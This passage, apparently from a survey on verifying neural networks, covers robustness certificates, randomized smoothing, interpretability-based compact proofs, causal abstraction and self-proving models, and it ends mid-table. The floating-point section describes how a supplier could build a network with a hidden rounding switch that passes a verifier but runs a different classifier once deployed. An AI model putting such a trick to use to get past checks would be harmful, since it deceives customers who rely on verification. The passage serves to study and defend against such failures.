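A wider version of the first network labels more images correctly, 85.37%, but is certified on only 60.28% of all images. It may be no less robust, because the verifier timed out after 1,000 seconds on 14.33% of the images for the wider network and 6.58% for the narrower one. If both networks are robust in all those cases, the wider one is robust on 74.6% of images and the narrower one on 72.6%. Certified accuracy therefore depends on the verifier as well as the network.

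### Certificates with a stated confidence

Randomized smoothing uses only the network's outputs, so it works for networks of any size. It builds a new classifier g from the original network f. To label an image, g runs f on many copies of the image, each with random noise added to every pixel, and returns the most common answer.

Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and f labels a noisy copy of x "cat" with probability p, which is more than ½. If somebody moves x by a distance r, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it. Here distance means the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. In the worst case, the probability of "cat" falls to

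Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z. This stays above ½ as long as r is less than σ·Φ⁻¹(p), so g's label can't change within that radius.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so engineers estimate it. Suppose f labels all of 1,000 noisy copies "cat". If p were below 0.9931, this would have less than a one in a thousand chance of happening, so the engineers can claim with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.9931. With σ = 0.5, the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.46, or about 1.23. If the change is spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, each value can change by about 0.022, or a little under 6/255.

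The formula is a theorem, but its input is estimated from a sample, so an engineer who certifies 10,000 images at 99.9% confidence should allow for about ten false certificates. The guarantee also applies to the smoothed classifier g rather than the original network f. A product that runs g has to sample again for every picture it labels, which takes time and can occasionally give the wrong majority label.

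Some entrants in the contest also report properties as proved without proving them. SobolBox searches for the highest and lowest outputs a network can produce and reports a property as proved if none of the outputs it finds violates it. Its developer calls these answers high-confidence but unsound. They earn the same points as proofs unless another tool finds a counterexample. The organisers counted two of SobolBox's answers as incorrect.

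### When the right label changes

People who use local robustness as a specification assume that changes within the radius don't alter the correct label. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested this assumption on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They used a published classifier proven to label at least 87% of the test images correctly even if every pixel changes by up to 0.4.

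A radius of 0.4 lets white strokes fade from 1 to 0.6 and black background brighten from 0 to 0.4. At 0.5, the allowed changes could turn any digit into a uniform grey square. No classifier could be robust at both a 3 and a 5 that it labels correctly, because it would have to give the grey square both labels.

Tramèr and colleagues wrote a program that takes a test digit and finds the most similar training image of a different digit, after small shifts and rotations. It then changes the test digit toward that image as far as the radius allows. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled the results, and a digit counted as changed if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. By this standard, the program changed 37 of 100 digits, and the researcher changed 88% of the 50 altered by hand.

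The classifier gave 96% of the program's images their original label, much as its certificate required, but its labels matched the human labellers' on only 63% of them. On the handmade images, its labels matched theirs 12% of the time, about the same as guessing.

The proof contains no mistake, as Tramèr and colleagues say, but the specification failed. If someone has redrawn a 3 as a 5 and the network still returns 3, people call the network wrong even though it has done what the property requires. By Turner's criterion, the property has no authority over such images. Something similar happened with ACAS Xu, where Reluplex refuted a property and the researchers kept the networks. Here, however, the verifier gave no warning because the property was true of the network.

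A classifier that keeps its answer when the right label changes can still do well on its test set. Tramèr and colleagues explain this with a mathematical example, simplified here to two inputs. The first input is +½ or −½, and its sign is the right label. The second is +1 or −1 and in general is almost unrelated to the label. But the dataset leaves out unusual cases, and in those that remain the two signs nearly always agree. A classifier that uses only the second input therefore scores almost perfectly, and it keeps its answer under any change of up to 0.99. Changing the first input by slightly more than ½ can reverse the right label without changing the classifier's answer.

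MNIST contains features like this second input. The number of pixels brighter than ½ is a fairly good sign of an 8 in that collection, and small changes to the pixels barely affect it, but nobody would define an 8 that way. An ordinary network agreed with people on 51% of the digits whose label people had changed at radius 0.4. Every network in the comparison designed for robustness did worse.

An ideal measure of distance, which might repair the property, would place every image closer to all images of its own kind than to any image of another kind. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as building a perfect classifier. Given the measure and one labelled example of each kind, an engineer could label any new image correctly by finding the closest example. The measure would therefore have to include the missing definition of a cat.

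The smaller the radius, the safer it is to assume that all images within it have the same right label. Tramèr and colleagues cite research in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10 and changes of 16/255 made a cat look like the print on a shower curtain. The six classifiers that Ladner and colleagues list have radii between 1/255 and 8/255, so the images each certificate covers probably share the same right label. But these certificates also require much less of the classifier, and they do not cover rain, shadows or a different viewpoint.

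In one set of contest problems, the input changes because a camera in a room moves slightly, and a detailed three-dimensional model of the room determines which images the camera could record. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 properties and refuted six. The movements are tiny, on the order of 0.01 millimetres for a shift or 0.00025 degrees for a rotation.

### A second network as the specification

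Researchers have used neural networks to generate changes that no simple formula describes. In another set of contest problems, one network produces slanted versions of a handwritten digit, and a second network must label all of them correctly. α,β-CROWN settled all 72 problems, proving 64 and finding counterexamples for the other eight. These results cover only the slanted digits that the first network can produce, which may not resemble those that people write.

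In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, as the first section explained, a second network takes the place of a missing definition. If g is a network trained to recognise stop signs and f is a network that drives, a requirement could be

{ g(x) = stop sign } a ← f(x) { a = brake }

The verifier joins both networks into one large formula and searches for an image that g labels a stop sign but for which f doesn't brake.

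The researchers demonstrated the idea on MNIST and German traffic signs. One property required a general classifier to recognise every sign of a certain kind that a specialised classifier recognised. Another used an autoencoder, a network trained to compress an image and rebuild it. Autoencoders usually rebuild familiar kinds of image better than unfamiliar ones, so the property required the classifier to be confident whenever the rebuilt image was close to the original. A third property limited how far the outputs of two networks could differ.

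A proof of the stop-sign requirement is useful because it moves the problem from the driving network to the sign recogniser, which has one task and is easier to test. If f brakes whenever g recognises a sign, then f ignores only signs that g misses. So if tests show that g misses 2% of real stop signs, f fails to brake for at most 2%. This helps a company that has a well-tested recogniser and a new driving network.

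But it doesn't solve the problem, because the 2% still comes from testing and the proof doesn't cover signs that g misses. A driving network that always brakes would also satisfy the requirement, so engineers would need another property specifying when the car must keep going.

The verifier searches all possible arrays of pixels, including meaningless patterns that g wrongly labels as stop signs. If f doesn't brake for such a pattern, the verifier reports a counterexample, and a person has to look at it and decide which network is at fault. A condition like the one on the autoencoder could exclude many of these patterns, but it adds another trained network to the specification. This makes the formula larger, and the method so far works only for fairly small formulas.

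### The network as executed

All the proofs above treat a network as a function on exact numbers. Computers commonly store a network's numbers in a 32-bit format that keeps only about seven significant digits, and in that format the order of addition matters:

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0
(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

In the first line, the intermediate result should be 100,000,001. The format can't store the last digit, so the computer rounds the sum back to 100,000,000.

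Each node in an image classifier may add up hundreds or thousands of products, and software libraries choose whatever order is fastest on a given chip. The differences are usually tiny. Jia and Rinard showed how an attacker could exploit them anyway. They trained a small classifier on MNIST and another on CIFAR-10, and used MIPVerify, a verifier that is complete in theory. Their method has three steps:

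1. Darken a photograph until the verifier can only just prove the network robust there. Darkening it by another ten-millionth or less makes the proof fail.
2. Use the verifier to find the image within the allowed radius where the margin is smallest. It will be barely above zero.
3. Add random changes of about two ten-millionths to this image, staying within the radius, until the network as executed returns a different label.

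Such borderline photographs exist for any continuous network that is robust at some image and doesn't give every image the same label. The smallest margin within the radius varies continuously with the image. It is positive for some images and negative for others, so it takes every sufficiently small positive value somewhere in between.

Jia and Rinard tested 32 photographs from each collection with five ways of running the same network, two on an ordinary processor and three on a graphics chip. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an image that the verifier had ruled out. They succeeded most often with a fast convolution method that rounds more heavily, finding such images for 25 of the 32 CIFAR-10 photographs.

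These failures require an attacker who can set the input to within a ten-millionth. With an ordinary photograph, the margin is usually much larger than the rounding error. A verifier with looser bounds also leaves some room for error. CROWN, for example, certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones.

That protection disappears if the attacker can also design the network, as a supplier could when a customer requires verification before accepting a product. Jia and Rinard built a network in which one node's output is mathematically zero for every allowed input, so it is always below a competing score of 0.0000001. CROWN certified the network. But when a computer ran it, rounding errors could raise the node's output above the competing score, and Jia and Rinard found failures with all five ways of running it. They also describe how to rescale the scores so that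 the tiny constant doesn't look suspicious.

In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues also designed networks whose actual robustness differs from what a complete verifier calculates. The error arises because the verifier rounds its own calculations. Verifiers that bound the rounding error throughout don't make this kind of mistake.

However, even a verifier that makes no mistakes can give a false impression of the deployed network. Suppose a designer includes a node that calculates d = (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000. In exact arithmetic d is 1, but on a computer that adds from left to right in the 32-bit format it is 0. If s and t are two scores between 0 and 1, the designer can set the output to

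max(0, s − (1 − d)) + max(0, t − d)

The output is s when d is 1 and t when d is 0, because the other term vanishes in each case. The designer can make s the score of a genuine classifier and t the score of one that gives the opposite answers. A verifier that uses exact arithmetic will correctly prove that the genuine classifier is robust, but the customer's computer will run the other one.

### Verifiers that account for rounding

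Jia and Rinard argue that proving robustness for a slightly larger radius than required does not guarantee that the extra margin will absorb rounding errors, because a designer can scale up the effect of rounding as much as necessary.

A sounder method is to round outward. The verifier keeps a lower and an upper bound for every value, rounding the lower one down and the upper one up. In the 32-bit format, the next number after 100,000,000 is 100,000,008, so 100,000,000 + 1 lies between those two and d lies between 0 and 8. That range includes both of the values the designer was counting on, so the verifier can't certify the network. PyRAT's developers say that their tool, which came third in the 2026 contest, accounts for rounding in this way when it runs on an ordinary processor.

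But outward rounding must match the way the deployed network calculates. If the verifier uses a 64-bit format, which can hold 100,000,001, it will find that d is exactly 1 and certify the network after all. The same happens if it subtracts before it adds. Jia and Rinard therefore suggest that developers of such verifiers state which ways of running a network their results cover.

Engineers can also remove the rounding from the network. If all weights and intermediate values are whole numbers and the sums stay small enough, addition is exact and its order doesn't matter. Binarized networks, most of whose weights are 1 or −1, come close to this. But exact calculation doesn't make them robust. The traffic-sign classifiers in the contest are binarized, and no tool proved any of their 45 properties.

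### Proofs that another program can check

Verifiers are large programs, and they have bugs as well as rounding errors. The contest organisers judged 94 answers from NeuralSAT, the fourth-placed tool, and one from the winner to be incorrect or to lack a valid counterexample. Two sets of problems exist mainly to catch such errors. One consists of networks built from 3-SAT formulas, as in the argument that verification is NP-complete, so the right answers are known beforehand. The other contains counterexamples that its designers made hard to find with the usual search methods.

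The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, gave no incorrect answers. Developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with an AI coding assistant, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8. A good contest record is some evidence that a program works, but a customer might reasonably want more evidence before trusting its proofs.

The remedy is the one that Arkoudas and Bringsjord described for program proofs: let a complicated program search for the proof and a simple one check it. Take the earlier claim that the small network N never returns more than 1.05 for inputs between −1 and 1. A verifier could record the split at zero that proved it in two lines:

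- If x ≥ 0, then N(x) = 1.01·x. Multiply x ≤ 1 by 1.01 to get N(x) ≤ 1.01.
- If x < 0, then N(x) = 0.98·(−x). Multiply −x ≤ 1 by 0.98 to get N(x) ≤ 0.98.

The checker only has to confirm that the two cases cover every x and that the multiplications are right. It can use exact fractions because it doesn't have to search. If a rounding error during the verifier's search made the proof invalid, the checker will reject it. Proofs about larger ReLU networks can take the same form, with a list of cases and a set of multipliers for each. The list can become very long, since every split adds a case.

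Ladner and colleagues describe checkable proofs as a longer-term aim for the contest, which does not yet require them.

A checked proof would have exposed errors like those that Zombori and colleagues exploited, but not the network with the hidden switch, because everything the verifier proved about that network was true in exact arithmetic. A customer would also need a bound on how far the network's output on a real machine can differ from its output in exact arithmetic. Fetzer's doubts about physical machines would apply to that bound too, but the rounding rules are a published standard, so engineers can reason about them. The bound would hold only for particular software on a particular chip, and a supplier who switched to a faster convolution routine would have to recalculate it.

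## Small transformers whose learned algorithm is known

Unlike image classification, arithmetic has a complete specification. Addition modulo 113, for example, takes two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and returns their sum, minus 113 if the sum is 113 or more. So 60 + 70 gives 17.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers on this task and worked out from the weights how the networks add. A transformer, the design behind today's language models, takes a sequence of items called tokens, here the two numbers and an equals sign, and combines information from different positions in a step called attention.

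### Checking every input

There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers, so anyone with the weights can run the network on all of them. If every answer is right, the run proves full functional correctness, which Albarghouthi called unrealistic for tasks like image recognition. It also avoids the rounding problems that Jia and Rinard exploited, because it checks the network as a computer executes it. The main remaining assumption is that the computer will do the calculation the same way next time.

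Armstrong's objection that a table of the test answers would pass every test doesn't apply here, since a table of all 12,769 answers would be a correct program. But the proof doesn't show how the network adds. It also quickly becomes impractical with more numbers to add: adding three would mean checking about 1.4 million inputs, and adding ten would mean checking more than 10²⁰.

Nanda and colleagues trained their main network on 30% of the pairs. It soon memorised these pairs, so it answered all of them correctly but got most of the others wrong. Its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. A single wrong sum would make the final network incorrect, so accuracy of nearly 100% does not prove that it is correct.

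### Addition on a circle

The algorithm that Nanda and colleagues recovered resembles adding hours on a clock. The network in effect places each number a at mark k × a on a dial with 113 marks, going round as often as necessary, where k is a whole number called a frequency. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding their angles. The main network does this with five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

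The sum 60 + 70 goes as follows for the frequency 14:

1. 14 × 60 is 840, which is seven full turns and 49 marks, so 60 sits at mark 49, an angle of 156.1°. The network stores the cosine and sine of this angle, −0.914 and 0.405. In the same way, 70 sits at mark 76, with cosine −0.468 and sine −0.884.
2. The attention step and the layer after it combine these numbers with the rule cos(α + β) = cos α · cos β − sin α · sin β and the matching rule for sines. The results are 0.79 and 0.62, the cosine and sine of the angle at mark 12.
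3. For every possible answer c, the last step calculates the cosine of the angle between mark 12 and the mark for c. The number 17 also sits at mark 12, so it scores 1. But 25 sits at mark 11 and scores 0.998, which is almost as good.
4. The network adds up the scores from all five frequencies. At frequency 35, the answer 25 scores −0.99, and its total is only 1.4. The right answer scores 1 every time, for a total of 5.

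This account allows a much shorter proof, at least for the algorithm. The total score depends only on how far c is from the right answer, so the proof has to cover only 112 possible errors instead of 12,769 pairs. If the five frequencies count equally, the highest-scoring wrong answers are those 16 away from the right one. They score 2.59, which is less than the right answer scores, so the algorithm is correct for every pair.

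The trained network follows the algorithm only approximately. It gives the frequencies different weights, and a weighted sum of the five cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in its scores. The proof would apply to the network only if someone showed that the remainder never makes a wrong answer score higher than the right one. The 95% is an average, so the deviation could still be large on a few pairs.

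Nanda and colleagues tested their account by removing parts of the network's calculation, a method called ablation. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores made the loss much worse. Removing everything except those five reduced the loss by 70%, so the part that the algorithm leaves out was slightly harmful. This is good evidence that the network mainly adds in the way they describe. By Turner's criterion, however, their formula is a theory of the network, and addition is the specification.

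The theory may also not apply to other networks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier findings that different training settings can produce qualitatively different mechanisms for the same task.

### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, turned an explanation of this kind into proofs about the trained networks themselves. They trained 151 transformers to return the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The transformers differed only in the random numbers used in training, and each had a single attention step and no ReLU nodes.

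These networks find the largest number by giving it the most attention and copying it to the output. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention relative to the other numbers by about 3.4, so in the sequence 50, 10, 20, 47, the 50 gets about 98% of the attention. The hardest cases are sequences like 50, 49, 49, 49, where the 50 gets only about 53%. Copying is less reliable when the largest number is below about 7, but only about 0.01% of sequences have a largest number that small.

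The theorems have the form

share of all sequences that the network answers correctly ≥ b

Gross and colleagues wrote programs that calculate b from the weights, and proved that for any weights, each program's result is at most the true accuracy. A complete proof consists of this general argument and a record of running the program on one network. The proof's length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in that run. As with most of the seL4 proof, a computer checks the record and nobody reads it.

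Because the general argument holds for any weights, a mistaken explanation can't produce a false bound. It can only produce a weak one. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on every network, and a selection shows how the guarantee weakens as the proofs get shorter:

| Strategy | Operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million sequences | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
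| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Bound parts of the calculation separately | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without the averaging trick explained below | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Also replace two components with simpler approximations | 2 million | 61.0% |
| The same, with a cruder bound on the approximation errors | 4 million | 0.0003% |

Running a network on every sequence gives its exact accuracy. A typical network here gets about 13,000 of the 16.8 million sequences wrong (0.08%), so it is incorrect by the strict standard.

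The strategy in the second row relies on the way attention mixes its inputs. In the sequence 50, 10, 30, 20, the largest number is 50 and the last is 20. Simpler sequences, such as 50, 10, 10, 20 and 50, 30, 30, 20, keep these two numbers and use only one other number from the list. Gross and colleagues proved that if a network is right on all the simpler sequences, it must also be right on the original. This makes the proof about four million times shorter. The proven accuracy is nearly five percentage points lower because a network may be right on a sequence even though it fails on one of the simpler ones.

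Shorter proofs have to bound parts of the calculation separately, which causes most of the loss in guaranteed accuracy. Suppose one part adds 5 to the right answer's lead when some number y is even and subtracts 5 when it is odd, while another part does the opposite. Together they always add 0. A proof that takes the worst case of each part separately must allow for −10, although no y makes both parts subtract 5. Interval arithmetic failed on the small network N for the same reason. The averaging trick moves the average effect of y from one part into the other, so that the two cancel before the proof takes any worst case. In the table, this doubles the guaranteed accuracy with no extra computation.

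Knowing where such a trick will help requires knowing which parts of the network vary with what. Gross and colleagues also found that, among proofs of similar length, the bound was usually tighter for networks that more closely matched the simplified picture of attention. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore uses compact proofs to grade explanations, measuring an explanation's accuracy by the tightness of the bound and its simplicity by the length of the proof.

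### Errors with no pattern

A simplified description of a network always leaves something out, and a proof has to allow for the largest error the omitted parts could cause. Suppose a score contains 100 unexplained terms, each either 0.01 or −0.01. If their signs are unrelated, their sum will usually be within about 0.1 of zero. But a proof that uses only the size of each term must allow for a sum of −1, which may be more than the right answer's lead over the alternatives.

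Worst-case error bounds get looser when errors pass through several steps. The attention calculation in these networks multiplies several matrices, or tables of weights. Gross and colleagues could replace the product with a simple approximation that added little error. But when they approximated each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, the error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy they could guarantee was too low to be useful. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up. If so, understanding a network better won't always make a short proof possible.

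*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) finds that networks trained to multiply modulo a prime use only a few frequencies and add on a circle, as networks trained on addition do. This pattern appears when each number is replaced with its discrete logarithm, the power to which a fixed base must be raised to produce it, because the replacement turns multiplication into addition. Modulo 7 with base 3, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, or 5. Without the replacement, the networks seem to use nearly all frequencies at once, which had suggested a messier algorithm than the one for addition.

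Researchers have since written compact proofs for transformers that learned modular addition and related operations. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that these proofs give useful bounds and that more detailed explanations give better ones. It says the main obstacle to proofs for larger models is the work of writing each one by hand. The paper explores deriving proofs from a crosscoder, a network trained to re-express another network's internal values as combinations of a few features. That could save much of the labour, but the proof would still have to bound the part of those values that the features don't capture.

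### Swapping a value inside the network

Both groups of researchers say their networks implement an algorithm. This use of "implement" doesn't fit accounts that define implementation by the designers' intentions, because nobody intended a network to add with cosines. Matching the cosine algorithm's outputs isn't enough to implement it either, since the table of 12,769 sums gives the same outputs without using cosines.

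Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, propose that a system implements an algorithm if changes inside the system have the effects that the algorithm predicts. Their example is a task that psychologists give to children and chimpanzees. Someone sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike, in the sense that both consist of matching objects or neither does. An obvious algorithm has three steps:

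- B₁ records whether the first pair matches.
- B₂ records whether the second pair matches.
- The answer is "yes" if B₁ and B₂ agree.

A small network, adapted from theirs, can do this when each object is a 0 or a 1. For the first pair, it has two ReLU nodes, max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁), whose sum p is 0 if the objects match and 1 if they don't. Two more nodes give a sum q for the second pair. The output is

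y = max(0, |p − q| − 0.99·(p + q))

and the network answers "yes" if y is 0.

If the objects are 1, 1 and 0, 1, the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so p is 0, q is 1, y is 0.01 and the answer is "no". To test whether the second pair of nodes plays the role of B₂, a researcher runs the network on another input whose second pair matches, such as 0, 1 and 1, 1. Both nodes for that pair then return 0. The researcher copies these two zeros into the original run and lets it finish. Now q is 0, y is 0 and the answer changes to "yes".

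Replacing B₂ in the algorithm with its value from the other input produces the same change. If the network and the algorithm agree under all such swaps, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. A program that looked up its answers in a table would have no separate value for B₂ to swap.

Trained networks rarely store a quantity like B₂ in dedicated nodes. In earlier work on this task, Geiger and others found no set of nodes in a trained network that passed the test. They found a match after rotating the space of node values, which means describing the layer by weighted combinations of its nodes. The definition therefore has to specify which redescriptions, or maps, a researcher may use.

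### Maps that fit any algorithm

The definition of causal abstraction becomes almost empty if it allows any map between the network's states and the algorithm's variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that under five assumptions any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves the task. The most important assumptions are that different inputs always produce different values in every layer, so each layer retains the whole input in some form, and that every output can be reached from every layer. When a researcher swaps values between runs on different inputs, a sufficiently complicated map can recover those inputs from the layer, compute the algorithm's answer, and put the layer into a state that produces that answer, so the map performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

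Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. One task was to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is Juana. The algorithm records whether the names come in the same order both times and uses that to pick a name. With a flexible map, language models with random weights passed the swap test perfectly, even though they couldn't do the task. In another task, the method failed for one algorithm, which starts by copying its first input. Sutter and colleagues attributed this failure to maps that were still too small.

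The result limits what researchers can conclude from a successful swap test, but they can still reject many empty maps by testing them on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues point out that their theorem relies on an extreme form of overfitting. When they trained a map on sentences with one set of names, it failed on sentences with other names.

Geiger and colleagues accept that, with unrestricted maps, nearly every network implements every algorithm, but they deny that this ruins the definition. In their view, it means that a claim of implementation can be true without explaining much. A good explanation should also predict what happens in new cases. If a child uses the three-step algorithm to compare pairs of shapes and pairs of faces, the child should also be able to compare pairs of arrows. An explanation that depends on a contrived map gives no reason to expect this.

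Another response is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations and other linear maps. Sutter and colleagues found that, during training, the success of linear maps followed a language model's actual performance more closely than the success of nonlinear maps did. But *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that even linear maps can mislead. Suppose a layer contains two numbers, g and n. The first, g, is −1 if a sentence is about a man and 1 if it is about a woman, and nothing later in the network uses it. The second, n, determines the verb, which is "is" if n is negative and "are" if n is positive. Both "the man" and "the woman" give n = −0.5, so the network correctly continues with "is".

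Now a researcher describes the layer by the sum g + n and the difference n − g, which rotates and rescales the original coordinates. The man's sum is −1.5 and his difference is 0.5, while the woman's sum is 0.5. Copying her sum into his run and keeping his difference makes n equal to (0.5 + 0.5)/2, or 0.5, and the network continues with "are". The verb changes only because the new coordinates mix g, which has no effect on the verb, with n, which does, so the swap test wrongly suggests that gender controls the verb.

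Sutter, Yao and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama 3.1, an eight-billion-parameter language model, when it added two-digit numbers. The schoolbook algorithm carries a 1 in 27 + 64 and nothing in 18 + 11, so if the model used it, giving the first sum the second sum's carry should change the answer from 91 to 81. They found a linear map that made such swaps work much better than rotations alone did. But when they deleted the part of the layer that the map used, the model still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with 99.1% before. This suggests that the model adds without the supposed carry, though it isn't conclusive, because language models can sometimes compensate for missing parts.

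Requiring a proof to be compact is another check on contrived maps. If a map is a long list of cases, a proof that relies on it has to go through the list, and it will be no shorter than a proof that runs every input. An explanation that shortens the proof and keeps the bound tight must have captured some regularity in how the network calculates. When a task has few inputs, running them all settles whether the network is correct, so the algorithm matters for correctness when there are too many inputs to run.

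### Estimating instead of proving

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that funded the work of Gross and colleagues, proposes replacing worst-case bounds with "heuristic arguments". Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu set out the idea in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022). A heuristic argument estimates a quantity by presuming that its parts are unrelated until someone points out a connection, and the estimate then changes.

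Suppose, for example, that we want to estimate how many whole numbers from 1 to 1,200 are divisible by both 4 and 6. A quarter of them are divisible by 4 and a sixth by 6, so if the two conditions were independent, a twenty-fourth of the numbers, or 50, would satisfy both. But both conditions require an even number. Half the numbers are even, and of those, half are divisible by 4 and a third by 6. Treating the conditions as independent among the even numbers gives ½ × ½ × ⅓, or one twelfth. The new estimate is 100, which in this case is exactly right.

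When applied to a network, the presumption handles the noise that the shortest compact proofs could not. In the earlier example, there are 100 unexplained terms of 0.01 or −0.01. If the right answer leads by 0.5, a worst-case proof fails because the terms could add up to −1. But if their signs are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance that the terms cancel the lead is less than one in a million. Gross and colleagues mention arguments of this kind as a possible way around compounding errors.

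Christiano, Neyman and Xu wanted a general procedure that would take a quantity and a list of arguments about it and return a reasonable estimate, but they left finding a satisfactory one as an open problem. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tried a narrower version in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They tried to estimate how often a small language model would produce a particular token when that token was too rare to show up in ordinary random samples. One of their methods splits the values in a late layer into two parts and treats the parts as independent. It can then pair the first part from any input with the second part from any input, so a thousand samples give a million artificial ones.

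This family of methods did better than plain sampling, but importance sampling did better still. Importance sampling looks for inputs that lead to the rare output, then corrects for having looked for them. On these models, finding real examples of the behaviour was more useful than extrapolating from ordinary inputs.

An estimate also lacks the permanence of a proof, which no further fact about the same network can overturn. A heuristic estimate can be wrong even if every step in it is reasonable. For example, if the 100 terms all depend on one feature of the input, they may all be negative at once, and the chance of failure could be one in ten instead of one in a million. A true observation can also make an estimate worse if it reveals one connection but not another that would offset it. A small program can check the arithmetic of a heuristic argument, as Isabelle checks a proof, but it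 can't check whether someone has overlooked a connection.

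## Models that attach a proof to each answer

Someone who asks a network for the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 needs to know whether that answer is right, but doesn't need a proof that the network is right about every pair of numbers or an account of how it calculates. If the network supplies a short proof with its answer, a simple program can check the proof without anyone analysing the weights.

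### Checking a greatest common divisor

Suppose the network answers 53 and adds two more numbers, 1 and −1. The checker first confirms that 53 divides both inputs, which it does, since 212 is 4 × 53 and 159 is 3 × 53. It then multiplies the inputs by the two extra numbers and adds the results:

1 × 212 + (−1) × 159 = 53

The first check shows that 53 is a common divisor. The second shows that it is the largest, because any number that divides both 212 and 159 also divides their difference, 53, and so cannot be larger than 53.

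A wrong answer can't pass both checks. The answer 51 fails the first because it doesn't divide 212. The answer 1 passes the first but not the second, since adding multiples of 212 and 159 always gives a multiple of 53. The same reasoning works for any two positive whole numbers a and b. If g divides both, and g = xa + yb for some whole numbers x and y, then g is their greatest common divisor.

This argument holds wherever g, x and y came from. A mathematician might have worked them out, or a network with random weights might have produced them by luck. Finding them can take some work. For 46 and 39, whose greatest common divisor is 1, suitable values of x and y are −11 and 13. Checking them takes two multiplications, an addition and two divisions.

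### Certifying algorithms

Computer scientists developed this idea for conventional programs. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) defines a certifying algorithm as one that returns a witness with every output, an easily checked proof that the output is correct. One example is the extended Euclidean algorithm, which takes integers a and b and returns their greatest common divisor g, along with integers x and y such that ax + by = g.

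Mehlhorn and Näher decided to build software that attaches a proof to each answer because of a bug in LEDA, their library of algorithms. The bug was in a program, added in 1991, that decides whether a graph (a set of points joined by lines) can be drawn on paper with no lines crossing. The algorithm was well known and had a correctness proof. In 1993 a researcher sent them a graph that the program had classified as impossible to draw without crossings, together with such a drawing. They needed some days to find the programming mistake.

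They then changed the program to return evidence with each answer. If the answer is yes, it returns a layout. If the answer is no, it returns one of two patterns found inside the graph that can't be drawn without a crossing. One of these patterns is five points all joined to each other. Users don't have to know the famous theorem that every undrawable graph contains one of the two patterns. They only have to understand why the patterns are undrawable. If the theorem were false, the program would sometimes fail to find either pattern, but a checker still wouldn't accept a wrong answer.

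Witnesses also make testing easier. A tester normally needs to know the right output in advance, but a certifying program can be tested on any input, because the checker verifies the output. McConnell and colleagues, who knew of more than 100 certifying algorithms, point out that a checker is usually much simpler than the program it checks, so people may be able to prove the checker correct even when they can't prove the program correct.

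### Self-Proving models

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, apply the idea to trained networks. Their definition uses an interactive proof, in which a verifier V questions a prover P. Here the verifier is a program that checks one answer, unlike tools such as Reluplex, which check a whole network. People write V by hand for a particular task. V receives a question x and a proposed answer y, may put further questions to P over several rounds, and then accepts or rejects. If F(x) is the right answer, V must meet two conditions:

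- **Completeness:** there is an honest prover that, for every x, always gets V to accept F(x).
- **Soundness:** for every prover and every x, if y is not F(x), V accepts with probability at most s.

The number s is the soundness error. For greatest common divisors it is zero, and V asks no questions. In other cases, V has to ask random questions. For example, someone who can't tell red from green can check a claim that two otherwise identical balls have different colours. She hides the balls behind her back, decides at random whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks the prover whether she did. If the balls are the same colour, the prover can only guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million.

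Neither condition mentions a trained network. Amit and colleagues describe the network's own ability with a third quantity, verifiability:

ver(θ) = probability that V accepts the answer of the network with weights θ, when x comes from the distribution μ

A model is β-Self-Proving if this probability is at least β. Such a model answers correctly with probability at least β − s, because V accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s.

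Amit and colleagues trained small transformers, with 6.3 million parameters, on pairs of numbers up to 10,000. In Transcript Learning, the model trains on complete records such as 212, 159, 53, 1, −1 and learns to continue them from the first two numbers. In Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback, the model generates its own answers and proofs, and training adjusts the weights only when V accepts. The second method needs no ready-made proofs, but it can't start with a model that never succeeds, so they used it on a model already trained on transcripts. They also tried transcripts that included the first steps of the extended Euclidean algorithm.

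| Training | Correct answers | Answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
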